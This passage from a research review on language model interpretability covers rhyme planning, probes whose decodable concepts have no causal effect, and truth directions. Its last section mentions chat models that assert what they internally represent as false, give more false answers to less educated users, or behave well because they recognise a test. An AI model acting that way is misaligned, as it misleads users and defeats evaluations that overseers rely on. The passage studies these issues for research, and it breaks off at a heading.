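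Later positions may use information that the model computed for another reason. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish pre-caching, in which a model computes something now because it will help later, from breadcrumbs, in which the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. Their experiments suggested that models the size of GPT-2 do little pre-caching but that larger models do more. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) favours breadcrumbs for Gemma 2, because pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later tokens than features with a direct use did. An intervention can't settle which explanation is right, because it shows only what a representation does now and not why training produced it.

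Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two causal conditions. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept. Suppose a model that has read "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin". If removing this representation stops the model from saying "Austin" later, the representation meets the forward condition. It probably fails the backward condition, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

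Hanna and Ameisen also asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal. In some models, a probe at the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. But when the researchers replaced the model's entire state at that token with the state from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model produced the other animal less than 10% of the time.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applies a similar distinction to positions inside a model. A position contains a planning-compatible representation if a probe can read the coming rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. It is a causally active planning site if replacing its state with the state from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the line towards that other rhyme. The stricter definition doesn't require the words leading up to the rhyme to adapt, so a position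 that merely passes on the rhyme sound could meet it.

### The line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3

Ma and Rui tested three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They then trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyme word from the model's activations, and tested the probes on the other 200.

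In the largest model of every family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was not clearly different from zero. Probes trained on ordinary text predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. Eight tokens is about the average distance from the line break to the rhyme word, so the couplets seem to require information that models don't normally carry.

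To test whether models use a planned word, Ma and Rui patched activations between prompts that differed in one word. In one pair, the first line of one prompt was "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the other prompt ended that line with "fear" instead. They ran the "fright" prompt with the activations at one position replaced by those from the "fear" prompt, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". One that did was "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of lines that took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

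| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information about the coming rhyme at the line break. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line, even where a probe could read the rhyme at the line break.

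In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word at a single layer redirected the rhyme, but patching the line break didn't. This reversed around layer 30 of 62. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this a handoff from the rhyme word to the line break.

The interval is wide because the main patching figures rest on only five prompt pairs, with 20 sampled lines for each. At layer 33, the success rate ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 across pairs. The prompts also supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which left the model less of the line to adapt. As a check, Ma and Rui steered with difference-in-means vectors for ten rhyme sounds, using far more prompts. They found the same handoff, with success rates of 0.85 to 0.95 at the line break, and steering there still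 had no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The difference between the models is therefore clear, although the exact success rate is uncertain.

#### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry rhyme information to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching any single head there had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word before it. Patching the top three together had almost no effect, but patching the top five redirected 46% of lines.

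In a stricter test, they changed only the last word's state, recorded what each head sent to the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The same five heads redirected 57% of lines, about 90% of the 63% that Ma and Rui got by replacing the whole state. The 90% figure is a rough estimate because the test used only five prompt pairs. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did MLP layers in a separate test. As with the AND gate in the toy network, a researcher who patched one head at a time would have missed all five.

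### Steering 23 models at two positions

In *What's the Plan?* (January 2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal among them. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they computed a difference-in-means vector from first lines ending in those sounds, then added it at a single token. Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

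The results for individual positions agree with those of Ma and Rui, who didn't test Gemma 2. The studies differ mainly in what they count as planning. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme. Steering it from "-ick" to "-ain" may be much like giving the model a first line that ended in "pain", and a model that improvises would also respond to that. Together, the studies also show that size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma does and a 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't.

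In Gemma3 27B, the line break is sufficient for the rhyme but not necessary. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the last word, the line break or both, and the model rhymed poorly only when both were blocked. Like the OR gate in the toy network, the model can get the rhyme from either place, so the last word can still matter after the handoff.

Their evidence about the words in between is more relevant to planning. They took second lines that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed the last word, along with the whole first line. They then asked the model to finish what was left. All 23 models still chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have led towards it. Lines written under steering led towards the new rhyme at similar rates.

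This test meets the backward condition, but it doesn't measure how far ahead the model planned. A model could improvise most of the line and still pass by choosing only the last few words to fit, as in "sun and rain".

### Choosing "a" or "an" for a later noun

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simpler test, because it depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article.

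Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed to choose "an". Multiplying random active features did not have this effect. These interventions changed little when the right article was "a", perhaps because the model chooses "a" by default and needs no plan to do so.

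Features for "accountant" might promote "an" only because their directions resemble the one for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker than when the other features could change, so the noun features seem to promote the article largely by activating other features.

Hanna and Ameisen also use a task in which the model has to write "there is 1 dog left" or "there are 3 dogs left". This addresses the objection that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, since the verb and the number are much less likely to form a unit. Small models worked out the right number but didn't use it to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". In Spanish, where the choice was between "el" and "la", the same interventions had little effect, mainly because the models had few features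 for the planned nouns.

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect with questions. Steering from the answer "eye" towards "heart" made all 23 models use "a" more often and "an" less often. They also asked Gemma3 27B how many keys were left after 4 of 7 were lost. Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and answer "1" in 58%. When they wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the wrong verb couldn't explain the wrong number. The steering had probably changed the planned answer. This was one of the most responsive prompts, and steering rarely changed the number on the others.

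These experiments are good evidence that language models plan one or two words ahead. In one case, removing active features was enough to change the article. Writing a couplet requires a plan that lasts a whole line.

### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence of such long plans in Qwen3. They traced circuits for couplets that the models had completed correctly. The larger models typically began the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active and caused the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Amplifying these features early in the line made most models rhyme more than two tokens too soon. When the researchers suppressed them, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously completed correctly.

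The models met the forward condition. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The largest normally rhymed about 60% of the time.

For the backward condition, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines, then let the model finish each line while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

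This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' positive result, which included Qwen3 models. But the two tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words in the second line could indicate the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering still supplied the rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the preceding words. Both results could come from a model that adapts only the few words just before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that work this way, including one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". But when they used such features to steer the 14-billion-parameter model on ordinary stories, only about 10% of the outputs included the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to it.

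### Failed replications in small models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), Jacopin reported replicating the Haiku experiment in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, because steering worked at only one position, the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word. Strong steering there can simply make the model more likely to output a particular word next. In July, Jacopin added a correction stating that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

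A follow-up, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), steered the models at the line break and had them write a whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. The line typically still ended on the poem's original rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out". The intervention strongly affected the next word rather than the end of the line.

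Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, "around", steering reduced the number ending in the new rhyme sound from 17 to 0. Scoring all the lines together could easily have hidden this drop, because the total rose from 21 without steering to 38 with it. Many of the steered lines merely repeated "around".

Jacopin had chosen features by which words they promote, so the search could have missed features that represent a plan in some other way. A further test on Gemma 2 2B used no features. It replaced the entire state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. Jacopin describes the Haiku result as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because the models tested had at most 2.6 billion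 parameters and Haiku is probably much larger.

### A planned word or only a planned sound

Another difference is that Lindsey and colleagues changed the word that Haiku was going to write, while Ma and Rui's patching experiments on open models changed the word that the line's ending had to rhyme with. Ma and Rui's result shows that Gemma-3-27B uses rhyme information stored at the line break, but the model may not yet have chosen between, say, "appear" and "near". They also leave open whether the model normally reads this information during generation or responds to it only when someone inserts it.

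Steering between two words that rhyme with each other is a better test of whether a model plans a specific word, because information about the rhyme sound alone wouldn't favour either one. Maar and colleagues intervened at the line break to try to steer couplets towards "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, so the larger model may represent something more specific than a rhyme sound. But they computed the steering vectors from first lines written to suggest one word or the other, so part of the effect could come from a change of topic.

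The evidence for whole-line planning is therefore strongest in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the features distinguished "rabbit" from "habit" and changing them altered the rest of the line. But Jacopin points out that the published results omit the steering strengths and baseline probabilities, so it is hard to tell how far the interventions went beyond natural values.

Newer Claude models show signs of the same behaviour. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary words. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a simple couplet, the method's output described a plan to end on "rabbit" before the model had written the line. Like a probe's output, this description is only a reading of the activations. To show that the model uses the plan, a researcher could replace "rabbit" with "habit" at its natural strength and check whether the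 whole line changes to suit the new ending.

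## Which concepts could be decoded but had no effect?

In several of the models that wrote rhyming couplets, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but changing the state there had almost no effect. Researchers had met this mismatch years earlier, when they studied what language models learn about grammar. A probe could read parts of speech accurately from a model's activations, for example, even if the model didn't rely on them. Researchers often took high accuracy as a sign that the model did, and three studies from 2019 and 2020 showed why that doesn't follow.

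### Probes that memorise

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained a probe to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from the representations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They introduced the control task, in which a second probe learns a random tag for each word. ELMo can't have encoded these tags, so the probe can only get them right by memorising them.

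| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

We can learn little about ELMo from a probe's score of 97.3% if the same probe scores 92.8% on a random version of the task. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, one probe scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

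Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it can change conclusions about where a model represents something. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). The probe was probably more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

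### A property that couldn't help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one training set, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense on other sentences, where guessing would score 50%.

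In one network, the probe scored 82.8% after training only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on the same number of mixed pairs. The results were similar for subject number and object number (singular or plural).

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input. Other researchers had already trained these embeddings on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63% with both training sets, still above chance.

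The parser the researchers used to find past-tense pairs was imperfect (its tense labels agreed with an earlier set 89% of the time), so the pairs probably still contained some variation in tense. They avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which the network had to decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect its presence well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller internal states, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant details partly because they have room for them.

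These experiments show that a network can encode a property its task didn't require, but they don't rule out that the property affects the network's answers, because none of them changed the representation.

### Erasing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, added the missing intervention. They studied BERT, a Google model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. To erase a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear classifier to predict it from BERT's states and then removed the direction that the classifier used. If w is that direction, scaled to length one, the new state is

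h′ = h − (h·w)·w

For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h·w is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08). h′·w is zero for this and every other input, so this classifier now gives every input the same output. A new classifier may still find the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the step until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

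They then checked how well BERT could still predict words from its last-layer states after the erasure. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
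| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could decode phrase boundaries quite well, but erasing them slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was 0.085. That correlation doesn't mean much with only six properties, so the phrase boundary result is better evidence.

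The large drops in the table are harder to interpret. Erasing grammatical relations left only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions hurt BERT more than INLP did, so the drop from INLP was not evidence that BERT used those two properties.

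Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, the average state for that label minus the average for all the others. Word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% for grammatical relations and to 65.4% for fine parts of speech, while removing the same number of random directions left it close to 94%. So BERT seems to use both properties, but much of the damage from INLP came from losing other information. Fine parts of speech also looked more important than grammatical relations, the reverse of the INLP result. They couldn't repeat the test for phrase boundaries because the data weren't available.

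### Counting objects in an image

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes, which it did perfectly on test images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches, and the model computes its answer from that token.

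In their main experiment, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and another contained only the same square. They copied the activation of the square's token from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, so the square's token must have held some information about the rest of the image. A probe couldn't read the count accurately from object tokens in these layers. In the final layers, a probe read it with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the token no longer changed the answer.

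By contrast, the count could be decoded from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still moving information from the object tokens to CLS in the middle layers but has stopped doing so by the final ones. The object tokens in the very last layer must have no effect, like h₂ in the toy network, because no later computation uses them. The experiment shows that they had already lost their influence slightly earlier. In an example with four objects, copying one object's token had no effect in any of the last three layers.

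The evidence about CLS is weaker. If a researcher changes only CLS in a middle layer, the unchanged object tokens can still pass it the old count. The count in CLS might therefore matter even though changing it alone has no effect. Changing CLS and the object tokens together would be a better test.

Huang and Chang trained their probes on only 750 images, so information that seemed hard to read might have been easier to decode with a larger set. With three objects, copying a middle-layer token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so these tokens may hold a rough count rather than no count at all.

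### Directions that decode better than they steer

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied relations such as "Paris is part of France" or "a dolphin is a mammal". For each category, they computed a direction in the space of its members' activations. To decode the category of "Paris", they chose the direction with the largest dot product with its activation. To test whether the directions affected the model's output, they subtracted the "France" direction at every layer, added the "Germany" direction, and counted a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

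| | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, decoding | 76% | 69% | 92% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, steering | 63% | 14% | 69% | 75% | 65% |
| Qwen3 14B, decoding | 76% | 58% | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B, steering | 55% | 12% | 25% | 46% | 12% |

For organisms, the two models differ by 10 points in decoding and by 53 points in steering. Steering that succeeds 12% of the time still has a weak effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of the same size succeeded 0.14% of the time, and Sakata and colleagues report a similar pattern for the other models.

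Qwen must represent these categories in some form that affects its output, because the test included only relations that the models had already answered correctly. The directions probably capture only part of that representation. Directions from one domain also decoded categories in other domains fairly well but mostly failed to steer there, so part of what they capture seems to be a general cue with little influence on the answer.

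### Readable after a thousand steps

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked this gap in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At eight points during training, Xun trained probes on four kinds of task and then steered the model along each probe's direction. The probes were almost perfect by step 1,000 of 143,000 in every model. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the right answer.

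Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The claim that they become readable is well supported, but the claim that they later become causal is less so, because the directions had no clear effect even at the end of training. About two of the 48 results would fall outside the "no effect" range by chance alone, so the five exceptions may mean very little.

The size of the push is another problem. Xun added a vector of length one each time, but in the largest model the natural component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. The same push was therefore about 26 times the natural size at the first measurement and less than half of it at the last. Xun also tried several strengths and found no response at any of them. But the largest effect anywhere in the study was 0.016, and the measurement noise in the two largest models was about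 0.03, so effects of that size would have been hard to detect.

The models' outputs did get better at distinguishing right answers during training, so something inside the models carried the information. Xun's result is best read as a warning about probe directions, which were also poor for steering in *AxBench*. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Removing a probe's direction had about as little effect as removing a random one, although replacing the whole state had a much stronger effect.

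*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if the probe relies on it heavily but swapping its value between inputs hardly changes the network's output. Such directions may explain why some concepts can be decoded but have no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses an SAE to separate the features in a probe that affect the output from those that matter only to the probe. It ranks features by how closely they match the probe and by how sensitive the output is to them. Ablating the features that ranked highly on both flipped the model's output much more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

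### Why a network would hold information it doesn't use

Sometimes a concept can be decoded only because it correlates with something the model does use. Elazar and colleagues point out that a word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role. If a model encodes position, a probe for grammatical role will do better than chance, even if the model never computes the role.

Attention can also copy information that the later layers don't need. A head copies a transformed version of another token's whole state, including every property that survives the transformation. This may be how the rhyme information reached the line break in Qwen3 and Llama-3.

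Other information is left over from earlier layers, where it was useful. An intermediate result stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, and training puts little pressure on the model to cancel something harmless. Phrase boundaries in BERT may be an example. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries at different depths, the erasure did the most harm in layers 5 to 7. BERT could have stopped using phrase boundaries after those layers, leaving them readable in the last layer.

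Something similar can happen during training. Wang and colleagues compared the predictions of two Pythia models with plain word frequencies. The predictions were closest to those frequencies at step 128 or 256 and then moved away, but word frequency remained just as decodable. The models may well still use word frequency as one factor among many, so this is weaker evidence that a concept can stay decodable after a model stops using it.

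Finally, the information may serve another purpose, such as predicting later tokens. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a model that estimates the direction a neutrino came from. Several physical concepts could be decoded from its internal state but had no effect on the part of the model that outputs the direction. The paper calls causality "head-relative", meaning that a concept can have no effect on one output but still affect another.

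### How a verdict of "inert" can be wrong

Erasing a concept may leave part of it behind. INLP removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers may be able to use the rest. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. BERT had evidently rebuilt most of the information from what remained.

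Erasure can also damage other information, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved for a simple case. Suppose a state has two numbers, one for profession (m, positive for doctors) and one for gender (g), and a classifier looks only at m. If most doctors in the data are men, a probe for gender may settle on a slanted direction such as (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing that direction turns the first number into

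m′ = 0.64·m − 0.48·g

A doctor with m = 1 and g = 2 now gets m′ = −0.32, and the classifier labels them a nurse. A doctor with m = 1 and g = −2 gets m′ = 1.6 and is still labelled a doctor. The erasure has made the classifier depend on gender, which it did not use before. A researcher who saw its accuracy drop would wrongly conclude that it had been using gender before the erasure.

Kumar and colleagues show that a probe can end up with such a slant even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, as long as profession predicts gender for the examples closest to the probe's boundary. This kind of damage makes an unused concept look used, so it doesn't undermine the finding about phrase boundaries, where accuracy didn't fall. A null result is more vulnerable to the opposite error, where a used concept looks unused. In the extreme case, the probe relies entirely on correlated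 features, and removing its direction leaves the concept intact.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores both problems. Completeness (C) measures how fully an intervention changes the intended concept, and selectivity (S) measures how well it leaves other concepts alone. This is a different quantity from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. The overall score is

reliability = 2·C·S / (C + S)

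An intervention that does nothing has S = 1 and C = 0, so its reliability is 0. It would also make every concept appear to have no effect. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses these scores to compare four newer methods. It measures the change with a separate probe, so "complete" means complete as measured by that probe.

Researchers may also intervene in the wrong place. Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT did the most harm at layer 11 when the word was visible, but layer 3 and its neighbours were among the most important when it was hidden. Someone who tested a single layer could easily have missed the effect. Even the right place can look unimportant if the network has a second copy of the information, or if later layers compensate for the change, as they often do after an ablation.

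The choice of behaviour matters just as much. In the table of BERT results, the word BERT had to predict was visible in its input, so it had little need for phrase boundaries. With the word hidden, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. This small difference suggests that BERT uses phrase ends to predict hidden words. Averages can hide larger effects on particular words. Erasing coarse parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy on hidden particles, such as "to" before a verb, from 96% to 19%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

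Sometimes the intervention doesn't work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested whether an answer that a probe could read partway through a model's written reasoning had any influence on that reasoning. A check fixed in advance required that steering the state at the point where the model gives its final answer should change that answer. Steering there changed none of 400 answers. The software was working, since the same kind of push changed the next word in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere. The study therefore called its steering results uninterpretable. Without the check, the results would have seemed to support the claim that the decoded answer had no causal effect.

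### What a convincing finding of inertness needs

A convincing study would start with a concept that is decodable beyond what a control task explains, and then show that the intervention changed it. After an erasure, newly trained probes, including non-linear ones, should fail to decode the concept at that layer and at later ones. Replacing the whole state with the one from another input avoids part of this difficulty, because the researcher doesn't have to find every trace of the concept.

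The study also needs a positive control, in which researchers use the same method at the same place to change a concept that the network is known to use. If changing that concept affects the output and changing the concept under study doesn't, a broken method is no longer a good explanation for the missing effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* comes close to including such a control, because ablating one group of features had a large effect and ablating another group of the same size did not.

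To rule out a badly chosen site, the researcher should try several layers and token positions, and change likely duplicates of the representation together. The tests should include behaviours for which the concept ought to be useful. For phrase boundaries, these might be placing a comma or making a verb agree with a distant subject.

A report of "no effect" should also give an upper limit on the effect, because a study with few tests can miss a small one. If a working intervention changes none of 400 answers, the true rate of change is probably below 0.75%, but if it changes none of 20, the rate could still be as high as 14%. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images in all, which is enough to rule out a common effect but not an occasional one.

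Even then, the claim covers only the place, inputs and behaviour that the researcher tested. Elazar and colleagues' data support the claim that the linearly readable phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer don't help it predict words it can already see, but not the broader claim that BERT makes no use of phrase boundaries.

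## Do internal signals of truth and of being tested drive what a model says?

A chat model may represent a statement as false and still assert it, because its answer depends on something else. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an earlier finding that chat assistants give more false answers when the prompt contains the biography of a less educated user. The model presumably has the same information whichever user the prompt describes, so a probe for truth might be a better guide to that information than the answer.

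If a model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested, the test overstates how well it will behave in ordinary use. A probe may detect this recognition, but only an intervention can show whether the good behaviour depends on it.

### Truth directions with similar accuracy and different effects

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which tries to make a model's answers more truthful by shifting its activations along truth-related directions as it generates text. Other researchers had found that truth probes could fail on statements containing "not", so the probes may have detected something that only correlated with truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore found their directions using some kinds of statements and tested them on others.

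They wrote simple statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and trained probes on models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family. By patching activations, they found that the state at the end of a statement influenced whether the model went on to label it "TRUE" or "FALSE". They computed directions from that state by difference in means and by logistic regression, which fits the weights that best separate true from false examples. They then added each direction to the state after false statements about the meaning of Spanish words, and subtracted it after true ones. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

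effect = (D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the push changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. When the push is applied to true statements instead, an effect of 1 means the model labelled them "FALSE" as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

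| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Statements about cities, difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

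The two city probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements, but their directions had very different effects in the 13-billion-parameter model. This gap mostly disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements was more accurate on the Spanish statements than a probe trained on "larger than" alone, but in the smaller model its difference-in-means direction had a weaker effect (0.26, compared with 0.71 for the "larger than" probe).

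Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression tilts its direction away from other features that would interfere with classification, which helps detect truth but doesn't help change whether the model treats a statement as true. Part of the gap may come from the size of the push. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, the push turned the average false statement into the average true one. For difference in means, that push covers the full distance between the two averages, while a direction at 60 degrees to it gets a push half as long.

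A direction can change a model's verdicts about truth without representing truth, as the last row of the table shows. The "likely" probes learned to tell text with a probable last word from text with an improbable one, and on some sets of statements they detected truth worse than chance. Their difference-in-means direction still had a strong effect on the verdicts, perhaps because the true Spanish statements were also more probable (r = 0.95). Marks and Tegmark also used only uncontroversial statements, so their results can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

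At one layer of the 13B model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was nearly at right angles to the direction that did so for the negated versions of those statements. Bürger and colleagues later corrected the treatment of negation with a 2024 probe that estimates truth and negation separately and keeps only the truth part.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

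*Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026) tested Bürger and colleagues' probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and read its activations just before it answered "True" or "False". When given a random true statement and a random false one, the probe ranked the true one higher 98% of the time. The model's answers were correct 40% of the time, and in one set of 800 statements it answered "True" to 710. The activations contained much more information about truth than the answers did.

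Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does affect the output. To see which parts of it matter, the researchers ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the gap between the "True" and "False" scores is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

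They then ablated groups of features. Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 27% of the answers. Groups that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and random groups 1%. A further comparison used 16 features per group:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
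| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The researchers selected the shared group partly for how sensitive the output was to it, which gave it an advantage over the probe-only group. Sensitivity alone can't explain the shared group's success, because the features that the output was most sensitive to changed only 5.4% of answers. But the shared group's lead shrank when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features changed 8.5%.

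The first row of the table also weakens the contrast between what the probe reads and what the model uses. The researchers chose the features in that row by how much each one contributed to the probe's reading when it was active, without any information about the output. These features changed more answers than the shared features did, so the probe helped find influential features once the researchers accounted for how active each feature was.

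Removing the 16 shared features had two thirds of the effect of removing the whole direction, and the study concludes from this that the direction's effect is concentrated in those features. That seems doubtful, because removing them changed the probe's reading by only about 5%. The features may change answers mainly through parts of the model's state that the probe doesn't read. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one SAE.

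#### Why the edit did not make the model honest

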